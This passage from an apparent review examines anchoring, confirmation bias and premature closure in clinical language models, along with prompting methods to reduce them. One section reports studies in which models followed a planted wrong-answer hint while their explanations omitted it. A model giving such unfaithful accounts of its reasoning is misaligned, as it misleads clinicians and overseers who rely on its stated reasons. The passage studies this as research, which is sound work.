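To show whether clinicians and models share a bias, the table should record the effect of a cue rather than errors in general. Researchers would write two versions of each case, as in the anchoring experiments, and sort the cases by whether the cue changed the judgements of the clinicians, the model, both or neither. Clinicians might recognise the second version of a case, so each version needs a separate group of clinicians, large enough to show a shift in a single case. Wodziński and colleagues had 35 experts,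 enough to look for an average effect but too few to fill in such a table.

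## Whether a model's written reasoning shows its bias

Measuring the effect of a cue requires at least two versions of every case. Many researchers instead use the quicker method of asking a model to write out its reasoning, then reading it and labeling the error where the reasoning goes wrong. Much of the published evidence for anchoring and confirmation bias in clinical language models consists of these labels.

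### How researchers label a trace

The work starts with a taxonomy, a list of error types with a definition and examples for each. Annotators read every trace, look for the first step that departs from sound clinical reasoning, and pick the type that fits it best. Two of them usually work separately, and the researchers then calculate Cohen's kappa to see whether they agree more often than chance would produce:

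kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 traces, each marks 20 as biased, and they give the same verdict on 90. If each had marked 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Some researchers then ask clinicians to rate how much harm each answer could do, and check whether the labelled errors occur more often with the dangerous answers.

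A high kappa shows that the annotators understood the definitions in the same way, but they may still have misidentified the true cause of an error, because two people who share a rubric can make the same mistake.

### GPT-4 and the cancer notes

In November 2025, Riaz's group at the Mayo Clinic published the fullest example, *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025). The group gave real patients' notes to GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4, and told it to answer questions step by step. To draft a taxonomy of its errors, two annotators read 150 responses about ten notes, recorded where each response first went wrong, and grouped the errors until 25 responses in a row had produced no new type. The top level separates failures of comprehension, such as misunderstanding the question, from failures of reasoning. The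 bottom level has nine types, including anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure and "stark omission", which means ignoring information that the answer needed.

The annotators then applied the taxonomy to 600 responses about 40 notes on breast and pancreatic cancer. To test it on new material, they labelled 822 responses about 24 notes on prostate cancer. Some of the prostate cancer questions asked for treatment recommendations, and the researchers had removed the doctors' assessments and plans from the notes.

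GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its interpretations, and 85.4% of those errors were failures of reasoning. Agreement (kappa) was at least 0.85 at every level of the taxonomy. The abstract lists confirmation bias and anchoring as the most common types, but anchoring is less prominent in the detailed results. In the breast and pancreatic notes, confirmation bias made up 25.2% of errors, factual mistakes 21.9%, distortions caused by the layout of the chart 20.2%, and anchoring less than 10%. Anchoring was more frequent when GPT-4 had to recommend treatment for prostate cancer.

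Two blinded clinicians also rated 487 treatment recommendations from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (clinically optimal) and compared them with 2024 American cancer guidelines. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored much lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omission were overrepresented among the potentially harmful recommendations.

This gives clinicians good reason to distrust a recommendation that follows visibly flawed reasoning. It is weaker evidence about bias, because a wrong recommendation is likely to receive both an error label and a low rating, whatever the annotators call the error. The study also did not have clinicians answer the same questions, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 made these errors more often than they do.

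Labelling by hand is slow, so Kenaston and colleagues tried to automate it with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were reasonably good at detecting that a response contained an error but poor at identifying the type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels matched the human annotators' on 26% of the flawed responses, and on 44% when the researchers asked about each error type separately.

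### Models that must ask for the facts

The cancer-note study gave GPT-4 complete notes, so it could not show how a model searches for evidence. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They wrote 20 difficult cases, nearly all of blood cancer, and gave them to 32 models released between December 2024 and February 2026. Each case had three rounds: a clinic visit, the first days on a ward, and the point when full genetic results arrive. At each turn, the model either requested one piece of information or committed to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

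Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, 40.2%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when several requested one or two items and then answered. Models that gathered more information scored higher (correlation of 0.69).

This is strong evidence of premature closure, and it comes from the log of requests, so it does not depend on interpreting the models' written reasoning. It is weaker evidence of confirmation bias, because Braitsch and colleagues counted requests but did not check whether the models avoided tests that could rule out the suspected disease.

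The researchers also describe "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" across the rounds. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. But the standard for a fully correct answer rose between those rounds, and about half of the diagnoses that had been right at first (156 of 307) also lost full marks. In one case, 26 of the 29 models that had correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder dropped to partial credit or worse. The researchers explain that models had rightly changed the diagnosis to acute leukaemia as evidence came in, but had left out parts of its formal classification. The lower scores in this case therefore reflect imprecision rather than anchoring.

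The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to label reasoning errors in 1,008 traces from the 17 models that disclosed their full reasoning. It found errors in 89 traces (8.8%), most often premature closure, anchoring, or ending the search after one plausible explanation. The taxonomy excluded wrong diagnoses, missed findings and incomplete investigations, which the researchers measured separately. Even so, 8.8% is low for models whose diagnoses were fully right less than half the time, and the labeller recognised no bias in the traces of most failures.

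One anchoring label concerns a 70-year-old man who had a new lump on his ankle and was taking two drugs that prevent infections in people with weakened immunity. According to the label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed he had HIV and fixed on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with it. He was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs because of a transplant for lymphoma.

This criticism is partly fair, because patients often take the same drugs after chemotherapy, and the model could have accounted for that. But the model made the error in the first round, and the researchers withheld detailed treatment histories until the third. Their own rule was to judge each error by the information the model had at the time. The published excerpt, from the model's first step, also lists seven possible diagnoses, including lymphoma.

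The confirmation bias label given to one Claude Sonnet 4.5 trace is harder to defend, because the model used new genetic results to reject its working diagnosis and reach the correct one.

### GPT-5.2's wrong exam answers

In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam between December 2025 and February 2026. They asked each question three times in the model's quick Instant mode and three times in its slower Thinking mode. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%, for a combined 46 wrong answers. Two human reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, compared the explanations with the official ones and gave each a single label. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.78.

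| Label | Instant (30 errors) | Thinking (16 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or contradicting the question | 9 | 3 |
| Availability bias | 7 | 4 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 2 |
| Premature closure | 3 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| All other types | 8 | 6 |

Anchoring and confirmation bias together account for six of the 46 errors. The five confirmation bias labels are not five independent examples, because they come from repeated attempts at only one question in each mode. Longer reasoning also produced a separate error on a question about how a drug disturbs the body's salts. In Thinking mode, the model identified the correct mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial", and gave a wrong answer in two of three attempts.

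An exam with fixed options and short cases gives a model little opportunity to anchor, so the low count may not carry over to patient records. But the three studies also define the biases differently:

| Study | Anchoring | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Kenaston and colleagues | A wrong step caused by emphasis on one piece of information | A missing check on whether the information suited the answer |
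| Braitsch and colleagues | Fixing on a first impression despite contrary information | Attending selectively to supporting evidence |
| Diyasena and colleagues | Relying too much on early information despite later contradictions | Favouring support for an existing diagnosis and ignoring contrary evidence |

In the cancer-note study, a fact could count as an anchor wherever it appeared, and "confirmation bias" covered missing checks that other researchers might call premature closure. The stricter definitions also overlap. In Diyasena and colleagues' example of anchoring, a patient known to have epilepsy collapses, the heart tracing shows a serious block, and the model diagnoses a seizure. This could equally be confirmation bias if the model thought of a seizure first and then discounted the tracing. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 analysis of DeepSeek R1, labels one of seven errors as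 anchoring because the model preferred a textbook diagnosis that did not fit the timing of a newborn's vomiting. Another reader might call that availability bias.

### Labelling with the answer in hand

An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong will look for the step that caused the error, and almost any wrong diagnosis involves giving some fact too much weight and another too little. Hindsight creates the same problem for reviewers of surgical complications. Several of Claude Opus 4.6's comments in the blood cancer study cite the reference answer, so it had that answer when it was labelling.

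Labelling only the wrong answers makes it harder to tell whether a bias caused the errors. GPT-5.2 gave 1,112 correct answers in the exam study, and nobody checked how it reached them. If it often settled on the first plausible option in those answers too, premature closure would not explain why it got the others wrong. Kenaston and colleagues avoided this problem by reading all the responses, and their taxonomy allows for a sound answer that rests on too little evidence.

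Annotators could further limit hindsight bias by reviewing a mix of right and wrong responses without seeing the final answers or the reference standard, so that they judge whether the reasoning was biased before they know what it concluded.

### Whether the trace states what drove the answer

Even a fair annotator can judge only what the model wrote. That written reasoning, or trace, is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, distinguish faithfulness from expressed reasoning, the quality of the text itself. Medical teachers developed rubrics for expressed reasoning on the assumption that trainees' notes give a meaningful account of their thinking, and Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers must test this assumption for language models. Sim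 and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, found few medical studies that examined how a model reaches its conclusions.

Unfaithful reasoning could mislead an annotator about the biases in dispute. In the earlier example, a model estimated the pancreatic patient's risk at 30% when given a colleague's figure of 50%, but at 18% when given a figure of 10%. If the model cites only the long operation, the diabetes and the COPD in its trace, an annotator would probably conclude that it gave the comorbidities too much weight, and would miss the effect of the colleague's figure.

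Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested for this kind of omission with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer, then checked whether the models chose it and whether their explanations referred to the hint. All three models date from 2025:

| Model | Chose the wrong hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that acknowledged the hint |
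|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

The hint was explicit, and a model has some reason to believe a user who says which answer is correct. A subtler cue, making B the correct option in every worked example, had hardly any effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of questions. But when the hint did change the answer, an annotator reading ChatGPT-5's or Gemini's explanation would have found medical arguments and almost never a mention of the hint. Claude acknowledged the hint in half of the cases but still followed it in most.

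In a second experiment, the models supported each answer with up to five steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that most of the stated steps did not determine the answer.

This second result is less persuasive because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text duplicates. Similarly, a doctor might diagnose appendicitis from the site of the pain, a fever and a scan, and keep the diagnosis if any one of them were missing, even though all three contributed to it.

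Afolabi and colleagues also found that removals changed a larger share of wrong answers to right than of right answers to wrong. But there were few wrong answers to correct (ChatGPT-5 had only eight). Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points in the three models, so the removals introduced more errors than they fixed.

The hint experiment has critics too. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a short text has to compress a very large computation and so may be incomplete. On general reasoning tasks, they found that many of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. When they gave models more computation to answer, the rate at which the models mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.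 Afolabi and colleagues had limited explanations to five steps, which may have caused models to leave out some acknowledgements. They had also limited Claude's output to 300 tokens (short pieces of text), yet Claude acknowledged the hint far more often than the other models.

This objection matters even without proof of deception. If a trace leaves out the decisive cue for lack of space, annotators will still attribute the error to something else.

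Faithfulness also varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning in earlier research described in *Lie to Me* (2026). The paper also describes other work suggesting that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the explanation it shows the user. The full traces in the blood cancer study could therefore be better evidence than the short explanations in the exam study.

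*Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (2025) tested small models on sorting patients by condition. A DeepSeek reasoning model often gave incorrect or unfaithful explanations, but its accuracy changed less than the other models' when the researchers altered the prompt. Judged by its explanations alone, it would have seemed less reliable.

### Whether better reasoning goes with better diagnoses

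Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* that answers with better written reasoning also tended to have better diagnoses. The two should have little to do with each other if the reasoning were mere decoration. In October 2025, they gave ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI the records of patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. Panels of two specialists had agreed on a diagnosis for 300 of the patients and written down their reasoning. Three language models then scored each answer against the panels' work. Scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they put the answers in the same order.

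The correlation suggests that a trace can help a reader judge how much to trust the diagnosis. But the same jury gave both scores and could see the experts' diagnosis. An argument for pneumonia will look worse to a judge who knows that the patient had a clot in the lung, even if the argument used the evidence well. Some of the 0.85 correlation probably comes from this way of scoring.

Braitsch and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to score the diagnoses and treatment plans and Claude Opus 4.6 to score the reasoning. Across 17 models, the correlation between reasoning scores and overall accuracy was 0.56. Their abstract describes the two as having "decorrelated", which is too strong for a moderate positive relationship. The study does show that reasoning traces can score well when answers are poor. The average trace scored 8.2 out of 10 on R-IDEA, a rubric for how well doctors document their reasoning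 in admission notes, and 91% of traces passed the threshold for high quality. Jiang and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how reliable R-IDEA is for language models' output.

Neither correlation is direct evidence about faithfulness. A model that picked its diagnosis first and wrote its reasons afterwards would also write better arguments for correct diagnoses, because the record contains more evidence for them. An overall reasoning score also can't show whether the weaker traces resulted from anchoring, confirmation bias or a lack of knowledge.

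### What a trace can establish alone

An annotator can identify some errors in a model's written reasoning without knowing anything about its internal process. If the model writes that the pancreatic patient has severe COPD, the annotator can see from his breathing tests that this is wrong. The annotator can also spot contradictions, faulty arithmetic and outdated guidelines.

Clinicians can use a trace in the same way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with written radiology cases. Step-by-step explanations helped physicians more than lists of possible diagnoses did, apparently because they made the model's errors easier to spot. An explanation can be useful even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer, provided the reader can check its claims against the case.

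Testing whether a fact influenced a model's answer requires changing the input. If the written reasoning never mentions that the patient can climb two flights of stairs, the model may have ignored the fact or used it without saying so. Removing the fact from the record and asking again would help to distinguish the two. If the estimate rises from 12% to 16%, the fact had been lowering it. A model can also cite the patient's fitness in its reasoning but give the same estimate when that fact is removed. Jiang and colleagues add that a change in the answer does not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful.

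Changing the input can also reveal errors opposite to those a trace suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, who gave ten leading models of the time 750 items from script concordance tests. In these tests, a doctor considers a possible diagnosis, receives one new finding, and rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become, on a scale from −2 to +2. Compared with expert panels, the models chose the extremes too often and the neutral middle too rarely. An annotator may suspect anchoring in a firmly worded trace even when the model has adjusted too much by moving to an extreme after one new finding.

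## The case for prompts that ask for evidence on both sides

If a model underuses the reassuring facts in a record, an obvious remedy is to have it list them before it gives an estimate. Psychologists tried this kind of remedy on people long before language models existed, and found that telling people to be unbiased did little, but giving them a specific question to ask themselves worked better.

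### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two instructions on people with strong views for or against the death penalty, who read research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier version of the experiment, people had become more convinced of their own view whichever way the evidence pointed (Stafford, 2017, *How to overcome bias*). The 1984 study told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a judge or juror, but this did not reduce their bias. It told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants did not favour the studies that agreed with them, and their views did not become more extreme.

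In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. A surgeon could apply the method to the invented pancreatic patient by asking whether the borderline blood result would have looked like a warning if the man had seemed fit at the start. This corrects how the surgeon weighs the evidence they already have, but does not make them look for more.

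Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, used the same idea against anchoring. They argue that people who compare a value with an anchor first test whether the anchor could be right, and so recall facts that fit it. On this account, anchoring is closely related to confirmation bias because it works partly through a biased search of memory.

In their first experiment, a man took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 experienced mechanics and car dealers, one at a time. He said he thought it should sell for 2,800 or 5,000 German marks and asked what it was worth. With half of them, he first mentioned a friend who thought his figure was too low or too high, and asked what argued against the price. The experts gave these average estimates, from which the anchoring index follows:

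| | After 5,000 marks | After 2,800 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| With counterarguments | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 |

Counterarguments reduced the gap by two-thirds among experts who had the car in front of them. But the friend's remark could account for some of the reduction, because hearing that 5,000 marks is too much gives a mechanic a reason to estimate lower even if no arguments come to mind. The experiment had no group that heard the friend's opinion without having to give reasons.

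The second experiment did not involve a friend. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events after comparing each with 20% or 80%, figures they believed to be random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and the rest listed none. The averages are in standard deviations above or below the mean answer to each question:

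| | No reasons | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 80% anchor | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| After the 20% anchor | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| Gap between anchors | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Listing reasons shifted students' estimates in the direction those reasons supported by roughly half a standard deviation, whichever anchor the students had seen. The gap between estimates made under different anchors did not differ significantly across the groups, but with only about ten students per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Listing reasons therefore seems more likely to offset the anchor's effect than to remove it.

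This complicates the case for two-sided prompts. If reasons for and against have about equally strong effects, a person who lists both could give an estimate just as close to the anchor as before. The experiment did not test this, because no one in it listed both. Its results better support asking about the side that a first impression leaves out. However, a two-sided prompt can be written without knowing which side that is.

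### How well the method works for clinicians

Medical educators use a similar procedure called deliberate reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, a physician reads a case and gives a first diagnosis. The physician then lists the findings for it, the findings against it, and the expected findings that are absent, and does the same for alternative diagnoses.

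Reviews of such methods are favourable, but the gains are modest. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016) concluded that guided reflection consistently helped, as did cognitive forcing, which makes clinicians stop and check their thinking. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) combined 26 studies and estimated that reasoning tools can slightly improve accuracy.

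Some individual experiments found no benefit. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports that students who used a short or long version of guided reflection did no better than students who gave their first impression. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a mnemonic called SLOW in a randomised trial where medical professionals solved cases written to induce bias. *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that SLOW made no difference to accuracy. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that evidence on considering the opposite is limited in clinical reasoning.

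*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports the result most relevant to risk estimates. Students who reflected on skin conditions diagnosed them much more accurately, but reflection did not significantly change their confidence or how well it matched their accuracy. Most of the clinical evidence is about choosing the right diagnosis from several, which is a different task from estimating a risk accurately.

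### Why a model might benefit more

Clinicians have to remember to reflect, and residents who had learned deliberate reflection did no better on later cases when nobody prompted them to use it. A hospital can put the instruction to reflect in every prompt to a language model, and a current model will nearly always list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, no matter how many patients came before.

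Asking for evidence on both sides could also help because a model generates each piece of text from everything before it. Mahajan and colleagues use this process to explain why an early wrong diagnosis tends to persist. But if the model has just written that the patient climbs two flights of stairs without stopping, it generates the estimate from text that includes that fact.

For this kind of prompt to work, the model must list the evidence on both sides before it gives an estimate. Clinicians using deliberate reflection start with a first diagnosis, and a model that did the same would create its own anchor. If it starts with an estimate of 12%, it may then choose and word the evidence to suit that number.

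A model can write a fact down without that fact affecting its answer. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, blanking out a phrase the model had quoted to support its answer seldom changed the answer. In the triage conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs but had trouble turning them into a grade. A two-sided prompt solves the problem of overlooked facts, but it may not help when the model mentions a fact and then weighs it badly.

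### A two-sided prompt for surgical risk

For the pancreatic patient, a two-sided prompt could follow his record with these instructions:

1. Start from the 30-day death rate among all patients who have this operation at this hospital, which is 5%.
2. List the facts that put this patient's risk above that rate, and note how severe each one is. Do not list the operation itself.
3. List the facts that put his risk below that rate, including normal test results.
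4. Name the findings that would change your estimate most, and say whether the record contains them.
5. Give the probability that he will die within 30 days, as a percentage.

The base rate comes first because considering both sides can pull people towards the middle. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests this could happen because people split the difference between opposing possibilities, or because they feel less certain and choose a middling answer. Moving towards the middle helps when the first answer was too extreme. But the middle of a probability scale is 50%, so a judge who has estimated a 4% risk at 12% would become less accurate by moving towards it. If the prompt states a base rate of 5%, a judge who becomes less certain can move towards that instead.

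The base rate also accounts for the operation, so the second instruction excludes the operation. For the same reason, the model should not list his ASA class alongside his illnesses.

Suppose the following multipliers, which are invented, describe how each fact changes the odds of death compared with the average patient who has this operation:

| Fact | Odds multiplied by | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|
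| Base rate for the operation | – | 5.0% |
| Mild COPD | 1.3 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes controlled by tablets | 1.1 | 7.0% |
| Climbs two flights of stairs | 0.7 | 5.0% |
| Normal heart scan and kidney tests | 0.8 | 4.0% |

The list leaves out his age because 70 is assumed to be typical for this operation. A model that stopped after the two diagnoses would estimate 7%. If it also counted the operation a second time and doubled the odds, it would estimate 13%, close to the 12% that the biased readers gave in the original example. With the full list, it would estimate 4%, which is his true risk.

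Under the fourth instruction, the model might write that recent weight loss or a chest infection in the past month would raise the estimate, and that the record has no information on either. A doctor can then ask the patient about both. Only this instruction addresses a biased search for evidence, because the lists cover only what is already in the record.

A real model would not multiply odds like this unless told to, and the multipliers are seldom known. Multiplying them also treats the facts as independent, but a man who climbs stairs easily is less likely to have bad lungs. The model will probably write two lists and then give a number that seems consistent with them. It could go wrong by counting entries instead of weighing them, treating two trivial worries as equal to two strong reassurances. The order of the lists might also matter, which researchers could test by swapping the second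 and third instructions.

### Other prompts that resemble it

An instruction to reason step by step leaves the model to choose the steps. It could accurately cite the long operation, the COPD and the diabetes, and arrive at 12% without mentioning the stairs. A warning about bias describes a possible error but does not require the model to write anything about it. The model can learn a method from worked examples, but it can also copy their format or give similar numbers, so an example patient's 20% risk might become a new anchor.

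When researchers combine these methods, it is hard to tell which part of the prompt helped. A two-sided prompt also makes the model write more about the case before it answers, which may itself improve the answer. To test whether asking for both sides helps, researchers would compare a two-sided prompt with one that produces about as much text from the same number of calls to the model, such as an instruction to list any four relevant facts. This comparison is especially important for reasoning models, which may already consider both sides without being told.

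### Warnings and worked examples on exam questions

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), a preprint by Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, describes a benchmark of medical exam questions that included an early test of prompts for reducing bias. It gives the wording and full results for six models, which are now several generations old. The researchers added one of seven biasing sentences to each question, such as a claim that most colleagues believe a particular wrong answer. They tried three remedies: a warning matched to the bias, one worked example in which the biased answer was wrong, and a pair of examples, one with a biased answer and one with an unbiased answer.

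GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, gained the most from worked examples. The table gives its results, with accuracy on biased questions averaged over the seven biases:

| Remedy | Accuracy with a biasing sentence | Accuracy without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 72.7% | 5.4 points |
| Warning | 70.9% | 72.7% | 1.8 points |
| One worked example | 73.1% | 76.3% | 3.2 points |
| Two worked examples | 74.9% | 75.7% | 0.8 points |

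Worked examples also raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions with no biasing sentence, so part of their benefit was general help with the exam. For each of the six models, accuracy on unbiased questions is the same with the warning as with no remedy, probably because the researchers reused the earlier results. If so, the table cannot show whether the warning also changed accuracy on those questions.

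The warning raised GPT-4's accuracy on biased questions by an average of 3.6 points, and four of the other models gained more, from 4.5 points (Mixtral) to 6.8 (GPT-3.5). But Mixtral and PMC-Llama became less accurate on those questions when given either one or two worked examples. Schmidgall and colleagues matched each warning or example to the bias they knew the question contained, whereas in a hospital nobody knows in advance which fact in a patient's record will mislead the model.

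One warning was two-sided in its wording. Against confirmation bias, the models read the instruction "Actively seek out information that both confirms and disconfirms your initial hypothesis". The biasing sentence had told them that they were initially confident in a wrong answer. The effect on accuracy was small or inconsistent:

| Model | Biased, no warning | Biased, with the warning |
|---|---|---|
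| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 49.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 25.0% | 28.3% |

GPT-4 had little to gain because the biasing sentence had lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. More importantly, the prompt told all six models to respond with only a single letter, so they could not list evidence for or against any answer, and none were reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Longer answers therefore cannot explain the gains, but the format also prevented the models from listing evidence, which should be the most important part of a two-sided prompt. The small effect shows that telling these models to consider both sides was not enough. The benchmark did not test what would happen if they wrote both sides down.

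### Prompts against premature closure

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested more recent models between November 2025 and April 2026. They defined premature closure as committing to an answer when the information does not support a safe one. This differs a little from settling on an answer before checking the available evidence, since a model could check all of it and still not know enough to answer safely.

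One part of the study used questions from two medical exam collections, with the correct option removed from half of them. A model could always decline to choose. Another part used 861 health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, many of which lacked important details, and 191 messages that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. One of these messages described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write a note discharging the child with antibiotics.

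Each model answered under a baseline prompt and again with an added safety instruction. For the exam questions, the instruction was to abstain unless the model was highly confident that an option was clearly correct. For the conversations, it was to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty rather than speculate if information was missing. The table gives the rate of premature closure before and after the instruction was added:

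| Model | Exam questions with no right option (MedQA) | HealthBench conversations | Messages written to provoke errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Every model improved on every task, including a second set of exam questions from African medical schools, where the results were similar. This shows that a sentence or two in a prompt can change how readily recent models commit to an answer.

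Two checks suggest that the improvement did not come merely from reluctance to answer. On exam questions that still had a correct option, accuracy fell by an average of only one percentage point in four of the models, though it fell more in Grok 3. In conversations that contained enough information, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere about 3.5% of the time with either prompt.

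In the conversations, however, the scoring favoured the safety prompt. GPT-5.4, also one of the models under test, judged whether an answer showed premature closure. For many conversations, this was defined as a confident answer without any hedging or request for clarification. The safety prompt told models to express uncertainty, so part of the measured gain shows only that they followed that instruction. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with GPT-5.4 fairly well (kappa 0.69), but it applied the same definition. The exam results do not have this weakness, because when a question has no correct option, choosing any option is wrong regardless of who scores it.

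The models wrote in the same format under both exam prompts, and neither prompt added calls to the model, so extra calls cannot explain the gains. But the instruction was about when to answer and did not include a request for evidence for and against an option, so the study supports prompting in general more than it supports two-sided prompts. The models did worst on conversations that lacked details but contained no sign of danger, where the baseline rate of premature closure ranged from 73% to 96%. A two-sided prompt that makes a model name missing findings might help there, because the conversation contains no other cue to stop and ask.

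### Several copies of a model that challenge one another

A user can also ask a separate copy of the model, which has not already given an answer, to argue the opposing side. In the GPT-4 experiment that Mahajan and colleagues cite, wrong first diagnoses stopped dominating the reasoning once several copies challenged one another. GPT-4 has long been superseded, and this arrangement adds more than criticism, because the copies also write much more text and give the system more attempts at the diagnosis.

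Zhiwen You, Xi Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, developed a more demanding version, in which the copies test the evidence by changing it. One copy of the model reads the case and chooses a team of specialists, such as a cardiologist and a radiologist, whom other copies play. Another proposes three possible diagnoses. Each specialist picks out the findings that support a diagnosis and edits them, for example by changing "fever present" to "no fever" or "severe pain" to "mild discomfort". The system compares how probable the model considers its diagnosis before and after each edit:

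probability gap = | probability of the original diagnosis, given the original case − probability of the new diagnosis, given the edited case |

If the model puts appendicitis at 0.90 with the fever and 0.55 without it, the gap of 0.35 shows that the fever was important to the model's answer. The gap can be zero even if the diagnosis changes, as when removing the fever switches the model from appendicitis at 0.90 to a different diagnosis at 0.90. The system therefore also measures how different the two diagnoses are. The specialists discuss the most informative edits until at least three-quarters of them agree. If they never do, a final copy of the model decides.

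The researchers tested seven models, from small open ones to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini, on 260 cases from three collections. For every model, the method had the highest average accuracy of the approaches they compared. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, rising 13.2 points to 39.0%, while a small medical model called m1 gained 2.2 points. GPT-5-mini reached 62.1%. On one collection of emergency cases, however, a small model called medgemma did better with worked examples (26.7%) than with the method (22.5%), probably because the examples showed how broad a diagnosis the scorers expected.

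The comparison included three other systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case, so extra model calls are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The researchers also removed one component at a time from the Llama system and ran it on 30 cases. Without the edited cases, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, the largest drop for any component. This test comes closer to isolating the effect of challenging the evidence than anything in the exam benchmark or the premature closure study. But the difference was only about six of the 30 cases, and removing the edits also removed their text and model calls.

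The probability gap measures how much a fact changes the model's estimate, which may differ from how much the fact matters clinically for the patient. If a model gives too much weight to major surgery, replacing "major" with "minor" in the record would change its estimate a lot. The system would then report the operation as important evidence, and the specialists might give it even more weight.

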